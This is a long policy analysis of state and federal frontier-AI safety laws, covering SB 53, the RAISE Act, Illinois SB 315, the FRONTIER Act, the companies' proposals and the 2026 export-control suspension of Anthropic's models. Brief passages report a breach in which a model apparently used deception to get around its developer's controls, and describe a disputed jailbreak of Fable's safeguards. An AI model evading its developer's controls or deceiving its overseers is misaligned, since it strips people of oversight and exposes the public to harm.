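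SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law does not impose a duty of reasonable care or ban the release of a dangerous model. A California State Assembly analysis lists late amendments that added exemptions and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

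A developer could therefore publish an undemanding framework and comply with the law by following it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. But the law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the penalty can also apply to false statements a company makes about its risks.

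Newsom's complaint about smaller models also applies to SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature conceded in its findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows that the bill would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repeals the original provisions and copies California's definition almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that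 the maximum penalties fell by 90%.

The amendment also removed a provision that counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one and spent more than $5 million on computing. The new version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses only the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a low-cost copy of a dangerous model can fall outside the definition.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Its definition uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a common model for the states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third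 party.

Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits begin in 2028, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations, including following its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe. This partly addresses the complaint that nobody would notice violations, but a developer with a weak framework could still pass the audit.

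| Law | People harmed | Damage | Listed causes | Main duties | Maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | $500 million or more, except for CBRN weapons | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including by precise instructions; crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparable grave harms | Reasonable care; safety protocol; shutdown capability; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly audit; incident reports within 72 hours | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%; also damages and court orders |
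| New York RAISE Act as passed (2025) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Safety protocol; safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk; incident reports within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million; also court orders |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Publish and follow a framework; risk summaries at release; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
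| New York RAISE Act as amended (2026) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration with the state | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026; Senate text) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As amended RAISE Act, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

### A cyberattack that injures 60 people

Suppose a man wants to attack the control systems of a regional power grid. He asks a frontier model for help, and it writes working attack code and explains exactly how to use it. He chooses the target, runs the code and directs the attack himself. The blackout seriously injures 60 people and causes $600 million in damage.

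Under SB 1047, this attack on the grid would have been a critical harm because the damage exceeds $500 million, the grid is critical infrastructure, and the model gave precise instructions. If the model had given only general advice, or if the attacker had targeted a chain of shops, the case would have depended on the bill's vague last category, which covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

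The attack would not have been a critical harm under the original RAISE Act, because 60 people and $600 million are both below the thresholds. Even a larger attack would probably not have qualified, because the act required the harm to come from either a CBRN weapon or a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A lawyer might have argued that the model had aided and abetted a crime, which the act also covered, but the man constantly directed the model, so it would have been hard to call its conduct autonomous.

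The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois share one definition of catastrophic harm. The attack meets its size requirement because more than 50 people were seriously injured, although the damage alone would not have been enough. But it doesn't meet the requirement about cause, and wouldn't even if the attacker had injured 6,000 people. The model didn't evade anyone's control, and it didn't act without meaningful human oversight, because the attacker supervised it.

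The definition covers help given to a human attacker for CBRN weapons but not for hacking. For example, it would cover a case in which an attacker received expert-level help with a chemical weapon that injured 60 people.

If an attacker gave an AI agent a goal and left it to work alone, the attack would be harder to classify, because none of the three laws defines how much supervision is "meaningful". Attacks like the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people approved the main decisions, would probably fall outside the definition even if they did far more damage. The developer is therefore less likely to have to report an attack if the hacker supervises the model closely.

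This is odd, because the evidence that models help attackers is stronger for hacking than for biology. Legislators may have wanted to avoid burdening ordinary security work, since security professionals ask for much the same help as criminals do. But they could have limited that burden as SB 1047 did, by counting only precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure.

Victims still have some remedy despite this gap, because all three laws preserve duties under other law. A developer can also voluntarily commit to more than the laws require. If its published framework covers help to human hackers, as OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings do, a state might be able to penalise it for breaking that commitment. But the developer could later remove the commitment if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

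The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, by contrast, fits the causes in the new laws, because no person chose the target, but it caused no known harm on the required scale. It might still be reportable under a clause on models that use deception to get around their developer's controls. That clause does not require an injury, but it requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes evaluations designed to produce such deception. The breach would very probably have met the test in the original RAISE Act, which covered any failure of controls, or any unrequested behaviour by a model, that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

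### What counts as public information

All three laws exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This puts part of the marginal-risk argument into law and settles the dispute over what a model should be compared with. A developer cannot defend its model's answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot would give the same one, whereas SB 1047 would have let it point to a smaller chatbot that the bill did not cover.

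The exclusion in the new laws is also wider because it covers any publicly accessible information, while SB 1047's covered only what an ordinary person could reasonably find. A detail in an obscure journal might therefore count as public even if no novice would find it without a model's help. A state could argue that advice tailored to one person's failed experiment is not available anywhere in substantially similar form, and no court appears to have decided the question.

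### The European list

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does not set a threshold for harm in deaths or dollars. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American compute threshold, poses this risk.

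Developers that sign the chapter must assess four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The man's attack on the grid would fall under cyber offence, which includes making attacks much easier for malicious people. The American definitions have no equivalent to harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

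The European list covers more but leaves more to judgement. A company in California can measure harm in injuries and dollars, while one in Europe must decide what level of risk is acceptable and defend that decision to the European Commission. Europe's possible fines are also larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code, though Google warned that European rules could slow AI development there. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

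Most of the leading American developers thus accepted a broader list of risks in Europe than their home states impose. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared OpenAI from complying with several sets of rules, but it would also have reduced California's control over its own rules.

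### Harms below the threshold

Much of what people fear from AI falls outside the American definitions. A hiring system that rejects thousands of qualified applicants because of their race is not covered, because it causes no physical injury or property damage. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over several years would probably not qualify either, since the deaths would not arise from a single incident. Theft by false pretences is a listed crime, but it counts only if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight and takes more than $1 billion in one incident. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not meet that threshold, even though they total $2 billion.

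Critics say the focus on catastrophe draws attention away from more ordinary harms. Lofgren raised this objection to SB 1047 in 2024, and Legal Examiner raises it about the Illinois act, whose incident reports don't cover disputed insurance denials or allegedly discriminatory layoffs. Companies may prefer rules about catastrophes because they can comply by publishing documents about events that may never happen, while a discrimination law could affect products they sell every day.

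Supporters of the laws can reply that other statutes already cover many of these harms. The layoff lawsuit against Meta that Legal Examiner cites, for example, relies on existing discrimination and labour law. Existing law is less useful against catastrophes, because a lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack comes too late for the people killed. A law that tried to cover every harm would also attract more opponents.

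There is little evidence on whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. California and Illinois have regulated both. Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, which deals with suicide among other dangers, two weeks after signing SB 53, and Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, the year before it passed SB 315. Neither case shows what legislators would have done with the time they spent on catastrophic risk.

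### Utah's bill and the liability shield

Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish plans for both public safety and child protection, and would have protected whistleblowers. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's lawmakers that it was categorically opposed to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died when the session ended in March.

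The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but many bills die in Utah's short sessions, so this one might have failed anyway. Still, the administration was willing to oppose a member of its own party over a bill that consisted mainly of disclosure requirements. Those requirements would not have stopped a developer from releasing anything, so the argument that regulation slows the race with China barely applied to them.

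OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that used the idea of catastrophic harm to limit developers' liability. The bill would have protected them from liability when a frontier model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people or more than $1 billion in property damage, including through a CBRN weapon. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson defending the bill as a way to reduce serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

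Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, explains that the protection applied only if a company had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. According to PPC Land, a developer could skip the safety protocol for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

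Under those conditions, a company that negligently failed to notice that its model could help make a weapon would have kept its protection. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually disregards a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous. The threshold would also have created a strange incentive because, as Munis describes the bill, a developer could be liable for an accident that injured 99 people but not for one that injured 100.

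There is a case for some limit on liability, because damages from a mass-casualty attack could exceed what any company can pay, and insurers may refuse to cover a risk they can't estimate. Governments have limited liability for nuclear accidents partly for this reason. But the American nuclear scheme makes operators contribute to a fund for victims, and the reported terms of SB 3444 include no such fund.

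Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261 instead, which would have required safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. SB 3261 would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits too, so its position wasn't simply an attack on a competitor.

SB 315, which Pritzker signed in July, contains no liability shield. OpenAI had told Munis in April that it would keep working with the states while there was no federal law, and that it hoped their laws would inform a national framework.

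## Federal bills and the override of state law

By July 2026 three states had passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Congress had passed none. Many companies and members of Congress think the federal government should regulate this risk instead of the states. They argue that a pandemic or a cyberattack would cross state borders, and that only the federal government has the intelligence and weapons expertise to judge whether a model could help someone cause one.

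Some people who accept this premise want Congress to replace the state laws with a national safety standard. Others want the state laws gone whether or not Congress replaces them.

The premise is a good reason for federal agencies to test models, but California doesn't need classified intelligence to make a company publish its safety plans. The federal and state governments could both regulate AI, as they do in many other fields. The case for an override therefore also depends on the claim that companies can't follow many different state laws without large losses.

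The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which CCIA assumed rather than measured. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but both that tally and OpenAI's count of 781 cover AI bills in general. Frontier developers face much less of a patchwork, because California, New York and Illinois share one definition of catastrophic risk and most of the same duties. That could change if the three states amend their laws or other states write their own.

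### Removal without a replacement

In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace state ones. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a federal broadband programme.

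An executive order can't override state law on its own. Preemption has to come from a statute or an agency acting under one, and courts decide disputes about its scope. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC made the same objection in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation could displace laws like Colorado's AI Act.

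Legal pressure can change a state law without a court victory. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it before any court had ruled. EPIC says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change. Colorado's original law mainly addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so arguments about catastrophic risk hardly applied to it.

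On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On paper this would replace state laws with federal rules, but a weak enough standard would have much the same effect as the moratorium. EPIC called the framework "light on protection", while CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said it underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI.

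### The draft of June 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, according to the legal think tank LawAI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities had motivated her. On 4 June they released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that four other members, two from each party, joined them.

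The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, but unlike the moratorium, it would have replaced them with federal duties. Those duties closely resembled the ones in the three state laws, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, or about $30 million for a violation that lasted a month, while the state laws cap them at between $1 million and $3 million.

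Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, defended the draft by saying that America should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*).

The draft met several objections. The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In Massachusetts, progressives criticised Trahan for supporting the freeze on state laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

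On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". One of them was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill had failed after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Their fear was reasonable, because the development of a model is often hard to separate from its use. A company could challenge a consumer-protection law by arguing that it would have to build its model differently to comply.

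### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking the frontier-model parts of the draft and introduced the result on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
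|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
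| Very large | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

A company would have to meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A research company with no products could therefore spend billions on a dangerous model without having to publish a framework or hire an auditor. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. When raising them, it would have to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

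The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws, but it covers help with a "cyber weapon" as well as with CBRN weapons. This closes the main gap in the state definitions, which don't cover help given to a human hacker, so the hypothetical grid attack that injured 60 people would probably count. A lawyer could still dispute whether the attacker's code was a "cyber weapon", because the bill doesn't define the term.

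The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. The bill exempts incidents that occur during evaluations only if they involve a model deceiving its developer, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable even though it began in a test.

### The verifiers

Auditors under the Illinois law check whether a company follows its own framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifiers for the largest companies would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because the benefits of a popular model are large and easy to see, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that it will contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

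The company would hire the verifier, but the Commerce Department would license it and could revoke the licence if the verifier lacked independence. At least every six months, the verifier would send its reports to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold an unfavourable one. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice as long as the company responds on time and truthfully. The department might fill this gap, since its rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action".

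Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the decision to release a risky model stays with developers, who have a strong incentive to release it. A verifier could not itself stop a release, but would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Victims of a catastrophe could sue the model's verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill gives developers no such immunity. Without some protection, few organisations might agree to verify models, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But under this clause, a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

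### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and without notice if there was no time to give it. The order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing at which the department had to justify the order, but courts could hear only constitutional objections until the Secretary issued a final order.

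A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not evade it through distillation. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would probably not cover open-weight copies that unconnected users already run.

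The same part of the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt to do so. If Congress also passed the AI Kill Switch Act, it would have to add an express reference to this section for shutdown orders on that ground to be valid.

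This limit responds to a problem seen in June, when the government used an export-control law to force Anthropic's models offline. LawAI, writing about the June draft, called it a serious problem for the government to rely on legally questionable powers that were not designed for frontier models and gave the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would not rule out every such move, because an official could cite a different ground, such as keeping a model from a foreign adversary.

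### What would happen to state laws

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause. The wording may not achieve that aim, because duties under a law already in force are arguably not "new".

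States could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. The clause, read literally, might let a state ban the release of a dangerous model, since a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. The bill would then override the mild laws that states have enacted but allow the ban in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. A court might decide that Congress meant to prevent such bans too.

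In places, the bill would remove state law without replacing it. It would stop states from requiring safety incident reports for any AI model, but federal reporting begins only at 10^26 operations. States could not require reports for a smaller model, even a dangerous one. The override would also take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. One of the bill's supporters, in a statement on Capitol Releases, asked that state laws remain in force until their federal replacements are ready.

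The override is narrower than the one in the June draft, which covered AI development in general, but it would not expire after three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that it would permanently limit the states' power to act.

Trahan has since proposed a weaker override. In an outline released on 19 November 2026, she replaced the clause with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to develop more capable AI largely without people (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by late November.

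A federal floor with the 72-hour deadline would presumably override California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, while a state could still require a report within 24 hours. A state law with a shorter deadline but smaller fines, for example, would be harder to compare, because someone would have to decide which law protects people more. A floor would also not give companies the single set of rules they want, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

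### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

Both companies have asked Congress for mandatory rules that would override state law, but both proposals also limit what the government could do to a developer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses the blueprint that OpenAI published in early June. Under what OpenAI called "reverse federalism", Congress would copy the common elements of the three state laws and then preempt the states.

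Politico reported on Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. Anthropic has not published the bill, so what is publicly known about it comes from that report and from a company spokesperson who confirmed the outline to Reuters (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
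| Outside review | Yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | CAISI tests every covered model before release; yearly audit | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | CAISI can't | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Limits on the government | Orders expire; no other official may act on the same ground | Developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline | Only for an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control; other agencies may not suspend models |
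| State laws | Override on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Override on "the same frontier safety risks" | Override of some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House for a voluntary partnership. It now accepted compulsory tests, and liability for severe harms with no blanket protection for developers. But Khan points out that the tests' value would depend on CAISI's capacity. If the agency were understaffed, it would miss its deadlines and models would be released untested. Even if a test found a serious danger, it would not block the model's release.

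Khan also found that OpenAI had specified preemption in far more detail than the test methods and definitions the rest of the plan requires. OpenAI did not define "severe risk", and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. If Congress enacted the override first, state law would disappear years before the federal system worked. OpenAI cited the government's access to classified intelligence and weapons expertise, and wanted CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it would test. Khan thinks that access is a reason for officials to run the evaluations themselves.

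Anthropic's proposal is stronger than OpenAI's because it includes a way to stop a model. It uses the familiar threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no recently disclosed incident has caused that much harm. But the test is whether a model poses such a risk, so the government would not have to wait for a disaster.

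Anthropic's proposal differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in when a court gets involved. Under the Act, the Commerce Secretary could act first, and a judge would normally review only a final order. Anthropic's proposal would require the department to persuade a judge before it could force a company to stop. This protects a company from a mistaken or vindictive order, but a judge without technical training might hesitate while a dangerous model kept running. The FRONTIER Act is faster, but it could leave a company shut down for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement.

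Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits after the June shutdown, but that doesn't make them unreasonable. LawAI, which has no model to protect, raised the same due process concern. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Its draft is consistent with that position only if it would be a strong law. According to Khan, Anthropic's June framework would have let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed tests, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. The reported draft seems narrower because the model would also have to pose an imminent risk of harm above the threshold.

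### The Senate

Ted Cruz warned against European-style rules in May 2025, but by September 2026 he was negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Aides and others close to the talks told Reuters that the bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). As described, the bill would also let the government block a release, allow the company to challenge that decision in federal court, and override state AI laws.

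The duty of care resembles the one in SB 1047, so the senators were considering a stricter rule than the disclosure laws it would replace. They had not decided how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

The talks had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that without bipartisan agreement, his committee could take up a bill only in the session after the election. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so readers cannot check the reported terms.

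Josh Hawley, who has a bill with Richard Blumenthal for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI, has also joined the Democrat Chris Murphy on the AI Agent Accountability Act. The act would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such liability could be easier to agree on than a testing regime, because the government would not have to decide in advance which models are safe.

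### After the elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but they can't pass an AI law alone. They would be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than they won.

The FRONTIER Act had gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but it will lapse in January unless this Congress passes it. Trahan's change to the override may win over Democrats, who disliked the June draft, but lose her the Republicans who supported preemption. Other Democrats want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law,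 will enter the House in January with a plan for federal safety standards that independent experts would verify.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write such bills. Meanwhile, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

At a public debate on 1 December, Fiefia agreed that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Schruers said the industry wanted one consistent approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that neither Fiefia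 nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia, who won a Utah Senate seat in November, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

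## Executive action in the name of national security

Congress has not settled who may stop a dangerous model, but in June 2026 the Trump administration used an export law to stop two. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, explains that they were the same underlying model. Fable was the public version with safeguards, while Mythos had some of the safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers.

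Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

### How the letter worked

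Commerce usually controls exports by putting items on a public list. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. This is quicker because BIS doesn't have to propose a rule or invite comments first. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had apparently never used one on a frontier model.

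Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, finds it odd that a regulation about a few countries was used to bar people from all countries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for seeing a risk, but calls the worldwide reach "without precedent".

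In a letter on 18 June, members of Congress asked the department whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### The jailbreak

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason orally, saying that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted the government after an Amazon researcher found the flaw.

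The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It added that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

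Anthropic also said that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

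Anthropic had an incentive to play down the flaw, and it could only presume that the report it reviewed was the one the government had acted on. But the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, quotes a security researcher who examined the findings and thought the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". However, Amazon had little to gain from a false alarm, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

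The central question is marginal risk, which testers could have measured by trying the same task on GPT-5.5. The government had good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but it could have published the result of that comparison and doesn't appear to have done so.

### Whether a reply from a model is an export

Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, and is called a deemed export. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of Fable's weights would probably qualify. But a customer types a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code.

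The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself reveal it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

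The Commerce Department could answer that access to a model amounts to a release because users can distill the model, a practice Anthropic has complained about. But recovering source code from object code is likewise possible but laborious, yet the regulations don't treat sharing object code as a release.

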